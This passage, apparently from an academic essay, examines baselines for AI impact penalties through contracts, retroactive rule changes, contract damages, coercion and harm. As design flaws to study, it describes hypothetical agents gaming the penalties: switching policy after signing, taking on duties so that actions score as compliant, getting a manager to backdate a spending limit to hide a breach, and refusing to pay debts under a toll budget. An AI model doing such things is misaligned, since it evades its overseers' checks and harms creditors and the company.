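Lindner and colleagues criticise inaction rollouts for another reason. An agent that jumps cannot plan its landing if the rollout assumes that it does nothing after take-off. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's own policy. With equal weights, the penalty for signing stays at 0.65 because "paid" and "overdue" tie. With the unequal weights, the penalty is 0.37 if the agent's current policy is to pay and 0.73 if it is to default. This difference is sensible, but an agent could sign under a policy of paying, receive the lower penalty, and then switch to defaulting on the due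 date without further penalty.

### When doing nothing has legal effects

These problems come from treating inaction as neutral. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Spilling coffee in the car is not a side effect compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The same can happen in a company with contracts under way. If doing nothing today would lose the company its credit with a supplier, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no penalty for doing smaller damage to that relationship. Lindner and colleagues observe that starting the baseline earlier may not help, because an agent can take over a car that is already moving. Similarly, a purchasing agent usually starts with invoices that are already unpaid.

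Inaction can have legal effects in at least three ways. A debtor who does nothing misses a payment and so breaks a duty. Silence can count as consent, as when new prices apply under a supplier's terms unless the customer objects within fourteen days. Rights can also lapse, as the offer of the chairs did on Friday. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the agent receives no penalty for missing the payment, accepting the higher prices or losing the offer, and may receive one for preventing any of them.

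The wording of a contract can therefore reverse the agent's incentives. Suppose a software subscription ends in December unless the company renews it. The stepwise baseline then favours letting it end. If the subscription instead renews unless the company cancels, the baseline favours keeping it. The company has the same two options at the same price either way. Only the default differs, and the suppliers who write these terms know which default suits them.

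Language models already lean toward inaction without any impact penalty. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions in which inaction led to opposite outcomes. In one question, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to, and in the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. A model that answers "no" to both prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer. Gemma-3-12B did this in 55% of 218 scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6.3%, and the eight models averaged about 30%. The researchers had selected scenarios likely to produce the effect, and in a random sample the average was about 17%. None of the eight was a current frontier model, and the larger models in each family did it less. Still, a designer who adds a stepwise penalty to such a model would strengthen a bias it may already have.

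Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues use theirs to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. In their view, if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, that outcome is not a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should be a safe policy. The first view is reasonable for a vase that the wind knocks over, but it fits debts poorly, because the rules of the institution already determine who is responsible. If a bill goes unpaid, the company is in breach even if nobody there did anything, and the company gave the agent the job of paying.

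Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline for the car, such as following the road, but they find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task. A compliant baseline, in which the agent performs its existing duties and otherwise does nothing, is easier to write down for a contract because the contract lists what its parties must do.

### What other people would have done

Any baseline that removes the agent's action also needs a prediction of what others would have done. Suppose the agent bids 3,000 euros on the company's behalf for some used desks in a sealed-bid auction and wins. A local college had bid 2,900. If the baseline removes the agent's bid and leaves the desks unsold, the agent's only effects are the sale and its benefit to the seller. If the baseline instead predicts that the college would have won, the agent's effects are that the seller receives 100 euros more and the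 college doesn't get the desks.

An auction is a fairly easy case because the institution keeps the losing bids and its rules determine the winner, so a program can delete the agent's bid and apply the rules to the rest. This fails in an open auction with rising bids, where the college may have bid 2,900 only because the agent kept outbidding it. It is even harder to know who else would have bought the last forty chairs from a supplier's website.

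If the behaviour of others is uncertain, the designer has to choose between one specific alternative history and an average over many. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the specific one. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and leave the vase alone in the other 90%, so it has to know which case it is in. A designer can fix the random seed in a simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this anywhere else. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead, because in a chaotic world any specific history soon differs from the real one in many ways that have nothing to do with the agent.

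For institutional facts, the specific history seems better where it is available. Suppose the college had only a 10% chance of entering the auction but did enter, and the agent then got the college's winning bid disqualified on a technicality. The college has lost all the desks compared with the specific history, but only a tenth of them compared with the average. Lindner and colleagues' concern about chaos also matters less here, because an auction's rules determine the winner from the bids and almost nothing else.

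An idle agent and no agent at all can also lead to different histories. The usual no-op action treats these as the same, whereas *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those of any action the agent could take. The difference can be large in an office, where everyone assumes that a purchasing agent that is running but idle is handling the bills. If the company had switched it off, a clerk might check the invoices and pay on the due date. The baseline would then be "paid", and the scores would be reversed, with 0 for paying and 0.2 for defaulting. These scores are right, but they depend on the clerk paying when the agent is off.

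### Which rules the baseline follows

The agent may also change the rules. Suppose it makes its unapproved 12,000-euro purchase on 10 June, when its limit is 10,000. On 20 June it persuades a manager to raise the limit to 15,000, with effect from 1 June. A program that computes the baseline by deleting the agent's actions and applying today's rule book would use a limit of 15,000 in both histories, so the comparison would not show the increase.

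King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, extend InstAL with an institutional state that includes a fluent active(id) for each rule, so the rules are part of what the program compares. An event mod(op, id, t) switches a rule on or off from time t, which can lie in the past. Each successful change creates a new version of the institution, and the program recalculates that version's whole timeline from the same initial state. Conditions in the rules can refer to the same moment in an earlier version.

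One of their cases simplifies a change in British tax law. The original rule taxes UK residents who are partners in a business anywhere, including Jersey. After a court challenge, the government retroactively replaces it with a rule that covers only UK partnerships, which cancels the past tax duty of a resident with a Jersey partnership. When the government later restores the original rule, also retroactively, the old duty returns. In a second model, human rights law blocks any change that would impose a past duty the previous version didn't contain. The restoration fails, but the repeal of the UK-only rule succeeds, which leaves the country with no rule on the matter. An agent that assumed every vote has its proposed effect would predict the wrong state.

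One rule change can also undo another indirectly. In another case, parliament requires owners to paint new fences white, and somebody builds a fence. A monarch then cancels the rule retroactively. When parliament retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, the duty to paint the fence returns, although this last change doesn't concern fences directly. The program has to recalculate the institution's history to find such effects, because comparing only the changed rule before and after would miss them.

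Even when the law clearly permits a repeal, how much the repeal undoes can vary. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) describes work by Governatori and colleagues that distinguishes removing a norm and all its effects from removing the norm but keeping some of its earlier effects. If the agent gets the company to repeal a policy that let staff order their own chairs, the first kind of repeal could remove the authorisation for every past order, while the second would affect only future orders. The deviation from the same baseline could therefore be far larger with the first kind.

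The backdated spending limit also hides the agent's breach. Under the new version, the 12,000-euro purchase was within the limit. The agent would have bought nothing in the inaction baseline, so a comparison of present states finds no breach in either. The remedy is to keep the old versions and store two dates for each rule. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) calls them valid time, when a norm has legal effect, and transaction time, when the official system recorded it. The new limit has a valid time of 1 June and a transaction time of 20 June. With the old limit and both dates, a program can work out that the purchase was a breach when the agent made it and that the manager legalised it ten days later.

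The two dates also let the program avoid holding the agent to rules it could not have known about. If a manager lowers the limit on 20 June and backdates the change, a purchase that was permitted on 10 June becomes a breach. A penalty for that breach could not have influenced the agent's decision, so the program should judge the purchase by the rules on record on 10 June. It should also include the breach in the state from 20 June, because the company may now have to deal with it.

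## Baselines that take existing duties into account

With a stepwise inaction baseline, an agent incurs a penalty for paying a debt on the due date but none for defaulting. The compliant baseline, in which the agent performs the duties it already has and otherwise does nothing, corrects this. In the five-state model, an agent that has signed has a duty to pay, so its baseline on the due date is D, "paid".

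| Action on the due date | Resulting state | Penalty, compared with D |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | D | 0 |
| Ask for a release | R or V, with equal probability | 0.2 either way |
| Do nothing | V | 0.2 |

The agent can reach only D from D, and it cannot reach D from R or V. Losing one of the five states gives 0.2.

The correction also holds over the whole purchase. Before signing, the agent has no duties, so its baseline is to stay in N. If the rollout after signing assumes that the agent will pay, signing scores 0.65. An agent that keeps its promise accumulates a penalty of 0.65, and one that breaks it accumulates 0.85. With the stepwise inaction baseline, these totals were reversed. This works only if the compliant baseline is reset at every step, because a baseline fixed on the agent's first day would leave out every contract the agent signed later.

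The penalty now favours paying, but it may be too small to change what the agent does. With β at 10, defaulting loses the agent 2 points. If the task reward is one point per 1,000 euros, defaulting on the chairs gains it 8 points, so β has to exceed 40 before the agent will pay. For a debt of 80,000 euros, β has to exceed 400, because the score of 0.2 doesn't depend on the size of the debt.

The agent gets the same penalty for a release as for a default, even though the supplier has agreed to give up its claim and the agent has wronged nobody. The designer can fix this by listing every ending that satisfies the creditor and comparing the agent's state with the nearest one. If the list contains D and R, a release scores 0 and a default still scores 0.2. The supplier refuses half the time, so asking for a release scores 0.1 on average, and the agent still has a reason to pay on time.

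### Conflicting, unjust and wrongly acquired duties

If the payment for the chairs is due on 30 June but the finance department forbids payments in the last week of June, no action on the due date complies with both rules. If the designer has ranked the two rule books, the baseline can follow the higher-ranked one. Without a ranking, the designer could list the outcomes that break the fewest duties and again compare the agent's outcome with the nearest of these. Paying and waiting each break one duty, so both would score 0.

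That is reasonable on 30 June, but the agent could have avoided the conflict by paying on 23 June. If the imaginary agent in the baseline performs each duty only on the day it falls due, it waits too, and the real agent gets no penalty for waiting. The imaginary agent therefore has to plan ahead and follow the course with the fewest violations overall. It also has to plan for all the contracts together, because if it spent the same money on two debts, the real agent would get a penalty for failing to do the impossible.

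Unjust duties are harder to handle. Suppose an AI agent works for a letting agency, and a landlord's contract obliges the agency to change the locks when a tenant is a week late with the rent. Under a compliant baseline, locking the tenant out scores 0 and refusing incurs a penalty. An inaction baseline gives the opposite result, which is better here. If housing law forbids such lockouts and the designer has ranked it above the contract, the baseline excludes the duty. If the law allows them, the duty stays in the baseline, because nothing in the record marks it as unjust.

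The designer could score each action against both baselines and use the lower penalty. The agent would then receive no penalty for refusing to change the locks, but it would also receive none for leaving any bill unpaid. A safer rule would waive the penalty only when the agent refers the matter to a person before the deadline, though an agent that did this constantly would be of little use.

Duties that the agent should never have taken on cause a different problem. After the unapproved 12,000-euro purchase, the company owes the supplier, so the compliant baseline includes paying. Suppose the contract allows cancellation within fourteen days. Cancelling might be best for the company, but it departs from the baseline, so the penalty discourages the agent from undoing its own breach. The designer can't leave the debt out of the baseline, because the supplier did nothing wrong. It would help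 if the company required an agent that overspends to tell a manager the same day. The baseline would then include the report, and the manager could decide whether to cancel.

An agent could also take on duties to lower its penalty. Suppose it wants to give a contractor access to a file store, which would normally count as a deviation. If it first signs an agreement that obliges the company to grant the access, granting it counts as compliance and has a penalty of 0. The agent could avoid the penalty for almost any action this way, unless the penalty for signing covers whatever the agent promises to do. The penalty covers this if it is computed from a rollout in which the agent keeps its promise, because that rollout includes the contractor's access.

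### Drafting instead of sending

Chen's insurance framework compares each action that changes the external part of the environment's state with a safe default. The external part includes "legal commitments" as well as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. The insurance contract specifies the default for each action, which is the least committing action that still serves the same intent. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for someone's approval, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed deletion.

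The toll for an action a with safe default a⁰ is

c(a) = ρ(L if the agent does a) − ρ(L if the agent does a⁰)

L is the total loss by the end of the period, and ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Both terms assume that the agent follows the same policy afterwards. A negative toll is set to zero, so the agent gets no reward for it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an invoice for 8,000 euros is fake. If ρ is the expected value, paying the invoice directly has an expected loss of 80 euros. If the agent instead drafts the payment for a manager to approve, the manager would recognise a fake, but there is a 10% chance that the manager will see the draft too late and the company will owe a late fee of 100 euros. Drafting therefore has an expected loss of 10 euros, and the toll for paying directly is the difference, 70 euros.

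Now suppose the insurance contract had named "do nothing" as the safe default. The company would owe the late fee unless the invoice was fake, for an expected loss of 99 euros. The toll would be 80 − 99 = −19, so the agent would pay nothing for the same payment. Chen acknowledges this dependence and does not claim that any toll is uniquely correct. It is well defined only once the contract has fixed the safe default, the later policy, the risk measure ρ, the boundary within which exposures add up, and the models that predict the losses. Chen's own choice of ρ gives extra weight to large losses:

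ρ(L) = (1/θ) · ln E[exp(θL)]

With θ at 0.001 per euro and the draft as the default, the toll for the invoice rises from 70 euros to about 3,400.

The operator has a financial interest in choosing a default that makes the toll small. Chen therefore requires the contract to fix the defaults in advance, so that nobody can pick one after seeing the toll. The same rule would make sense for any impact penalty.

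This baseline works well for new commitments but badly for existing ones. A drafted acceptance email creates no contract, so the toll covers everything that signing adds, and a person can still send the draft if the purchase is a good one. But if nobody approves a payment on an existing debt by the deadline, the debt goes into default. An agent that ignores an invoice never incurs a toll, because Chen applies tolls only to actions whose effects on the external state differ from those of doing nothing.

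Chen also proposes a budget for tolls. A gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. If the estimates are reliable, the agent's total toll stays within the budget with high probability. But with a budget of 100 euros and two invoices at 70 each, the gate could replace the second payment with a draft on the afternoon it was due. Chen warns that tolls can lead an agent to simply refuse when no safer substitute exists, and refusing to pay a debt is a breach. A designer could avoid this by comparing actions that take on duties with the draft, and actions that perform duties with the compliant baseline.

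### The position without the promise and the position with it kept

Courts need a baseline too when they award damages for a broken contract. Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, an article that still shapes how lawyers discuss the subject, distinguish three interests that damages can protect:

- **Restitution:** the party that broke the promise gives back what it received from the other.
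- **Reliance:** the disappointed party returns to the position it was in before the promise.
- **Expectation:** the disappointed party gets to the position it would have been in if the other had kept the promise.

Suppose a supplier agrees to make forty chairs to order for 8,000 euros, and the work will cost it 6,000. After the supplier has spent 4,000 euros that it cannot recover, the purchasing agent cancels without the right to do so.

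| Supplier's position | Euros | Loss from the breach, by this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| After the breach | −4,000 | |
| If there had been no promise | 0 | 4,000 |
| If the company had kept its promise | +2,000 | 6,000 |

The restitution interest is zero here because the company has received nothing. In an example from Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a customer backs out of a $100,000 building contract after the builder has spent $60,000 of an expected $90,000 in costs. The expectation interest is $70,000 and the reliance interest is $60,000. The restitution interest is $40,000 if the half-finished building is worth that much to the customer.

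The reliance position resembles an inaction baseline that starts just before the agent signs, and the expectation position resembles a compliant baseline. However, both measure the other party's finances rather than the agent's options, so the loss grows with the size of the contract. This would fix the penalty that stays at 0.2 however large the debt is.

The reliance and expectation baselines differ most when the agent cancels early. An hour after signing, before the supplier has bought any wood, the reliance loss is 0 and the expectation loss is 2,000 euros. The reliance baseline suits an agent that notices a mistake and corrects it before anyone has lost money. But it would also let an agent sign with five suppliers, wait for prices to move, and break four of the contracts before work began without a penalty.

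Reliance can include lost opportunities as well as spending. If the supplier turned away another customer to make these chairs, losing a profit of 1,800 euros, its position without the promise would have been +1,800, and the loss from the late cancellation would be 5,800. Fuller and Perdue leave open whether courts should compensate such losses. A program would have trouble estimating them, because it would have to predict what the supplier would have done with its week without the promise.

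The expectation baseline fails when the deal was bad for the other party. If the chairs would have cost the supplier 9,000 euros to make, an immediate cancellation saves it 1,000 euros. A penalty on financial losses would then be zero, although the company has broken its promise and the supplier may have wanted the job for other reasons.

Fuller and Perdue consider restitution the strongest of the three claims, because one party has gained what the other lost, and expectation the weakest. They point out that compensation for a lost expectation gives people something they never had. Not having it counts as a loss "only by reference to an unstated ought", so someone first has to decide that the company should have kept its promise.

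### Threats and harms

Philosophers have the same difficulty with coercion. In many theories, a proposal is coercive if it makes its recipient worse off than some baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* illustrates the possible baselines with a robber who demands a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by expects to keep the money, wants to keep it and has a right to keep it, so the proposal is coercive under all three baselines.

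Robert Nozick's 1969 account distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses two cases in which the two meanings give different answers. In the first, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict but a threat compared with what morality requires, and Nozick calls it a threat. In the second, a drug supplier who normally charges an addict 20 dollars now demands a disagreeable task as well. If we suppose that morality requires the supplier to provide no drugs at all, the proposal is an offer by that standard, but Nozick calls it a threat because of what the addict would predict. When the predicted and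 morally required courses of events differ, he uses the one the recipient would prefer.

A purchasing agent could act like the slave owner on a small scale. Suppose the company habitually ignores its invoices, and the agent offers to pay one if the supplier takes 10% off. Compared with a predictive baseline, this looks like a favour to the supplier, but compared with a compliant baseline, the supplier loses 10% of what the company owes it.

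The drug case also has an office counterpart, in which an agent has issued canteen passes to a contractor's cleaners every month for years, without any duty to do so, and now demands a lower price from the contractor for continuing. In a compliant baseline, the agent performs its duties and does nothing else, so it issues no passes. An impact measure using that baseline therefore doesn't count the cleaners' loss if the agent stops issuing them.

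The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices, which makes customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. For contracts, the record of duties is a good way to tell a poorer offer from a threat. If the supplier says "500 euros more or no chairs" before the company accepts its offer, it is quoting a new price, but after the acceptance it has a duty to deliver, so saying the same thing is a threat to break the contract.

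Formal theories of harm also need a default. According to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

Here u(o) is the person's utility in the actual outcome, d is a default utility, and o′ is a better outcome that the person would have had if the action had not caused o. Failing to act can also be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. An unpaid debt can therefore count as a harm without a special rule for omissions.

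In many cases, whether an act counts as harm depends on the value of d. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is no worse off than he was entitled to expect, so there is no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that the default includes the clubs. They also think that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where waiters don't expect one. They offer no general method for choosing d. A record of duties would not settle the American case, because the customer breaks no duty by leaving nothing.

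*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action. The harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under that action, and outcomes in which they would have been worse off don't reduce it. The paper's decision rule subtracts a multiple of this harm from utility, much as an impact penalty subtracts a multiple of the deviation from the baseline.

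Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A doctor who withholds it causes no harm if the default is "no treatment". If the default is the treatment, the expected harm is the chance that the patient dies untreated and would have been cured by the treatment, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They use the treatment as the default for a doctor whose guidelines require it, and "no treatment" for a passer-by with no duty of care. They also say that a shop clerk who withholds golf clubs harms a customer who has already paid for them. These defaults are compliant baselines, though Richens and colleagues don't call them that.

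Beckers and colleagues don't always use the action that duty requires as the baseline, however. When a doctor gives a treatment that the guidelines require and the patient dies of an allergic reaction, they compare the outcome with no treatment. A compliant baseline would be the treatment itself, so the harm would be zero. They raise this kind of case as an objection to default actions in general. The same problem arises for an office agent if a contract obliges the company to delete a former client's files and the deletion destroys the only copy of something a third party needs. A compliant baseline gives that deletion a score of zero.

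Measuring harm against a default utility d can miss an unpaid debt. Richens and colleagues describe a theft in which a sympathetic colleague reimburses the victim. The victim ends up with as much money as before, so if d is that amount, the theft counts as harmless. Likewise, if an insurer covers the company's unpaid bill, the supplier has its 8,000 euros and the company's failure to pay counts as harmless. A record of duties still shows that the company failed to pay.

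The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that drives into a safety fence, injuring its passenger Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer's model has two options, the fence or the crash. Bob's model adds a third, in which the car alerts him and he steers around the obstacle. Under the stricter of their two definitions of harm, the car harmed Bob only if the third option belongs in the model. Similarly, in the conflict over the June payment, a model that starts on 24 June includes only options that breach a duty, while one that starts a day earlier includes the option of paying in time.

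### Whether the baseline assumes what it should supply

Designers wanted impact penalties partly to avoid having to say which changes are bad, but a compliant baseline seems to require them to say so. The designer assumes that the company ought to pay, builds a baseline in which it pays, and then finds that failing to pay has an impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* observes that side-effects research uses baselines to measure and limit what an agent changes, not to judge how well it performs. A compliant baseline appears to build such a judgement into the measurement.

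The best reply is that duties are facts about an institution. "The company owes 8,000 euros" can be true under a contract that everyone involved considers unfair, and a lawyer can state what a law requires while campaigning to repeal it. The program derives the duty from the acceptance email and the rules on contracts, without needing the premise that default is bad. The reasoning is therefore not strictly circular, and recording a duty does not imply approval of it.

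The reply also weakens Fuller and Perdue's puzzle about compensating people for something they never had. *The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, a later response to their article, describes them as alleging a basic contradiction at the centre of the law's analysis. But in a joint state the supplier has a claim to payment from the moment the agent accepts, so a default deprives the supplier of the benefit of a claim that was already in the record.

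The reply doesn't explain why the agent should be measured against this record and not another. Suppose several furniture dealers secretly agree never to sell a chair for less than 200 euros. Their ring has members, meetings and fines, and a programmer could write its rules in InstAL as easily as the rules of sale. The program would derive a duty to keep prices up, and a dealer's agent that sold a chair for 150 euros would get a penalty. That duty is a fact about the ring, just as the debt is a fact about the contract. A designer should leave the ring out, but doing so takes a moral or legal judgement that the record doesn't contain. Including only institutions that the law recognises would exclude the ring, but it would keep the lockout clause wherever that clause is legal.

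The record doesn't determine the size of the penalty either. Fuller and Perdue compare a contract to a statute without penalties, because contracts usually don't specify what should happen after a breach. The duty to pay 8,000 euros determines what counts as a breach, but the designer still has to choose whether to measure the loss by reliance, expectation or something else.

A compliant baseline needs a value judgement, but so do the alternatives. An inaction baseline treats whatever would happen if the agent didn't act as acceptable, including an unpaid bill. Chen's safe default treats a delay for approval as acceptable. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy and suggest that experts could design one, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Those experts would have to decide what counts as safe.

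The compliant baseline reduces the number of judgements the designer must make, because the designer chooses and ranks a few institutions instead of assigning a value to every outcome. Most of the duties also come from people other than the designer of the reward, so a mistake in the reward is less likely to be repeated in the baseline. This advantage is smallest for contracts that the agent signed itself, since a faulty reward may have led it to sign them.
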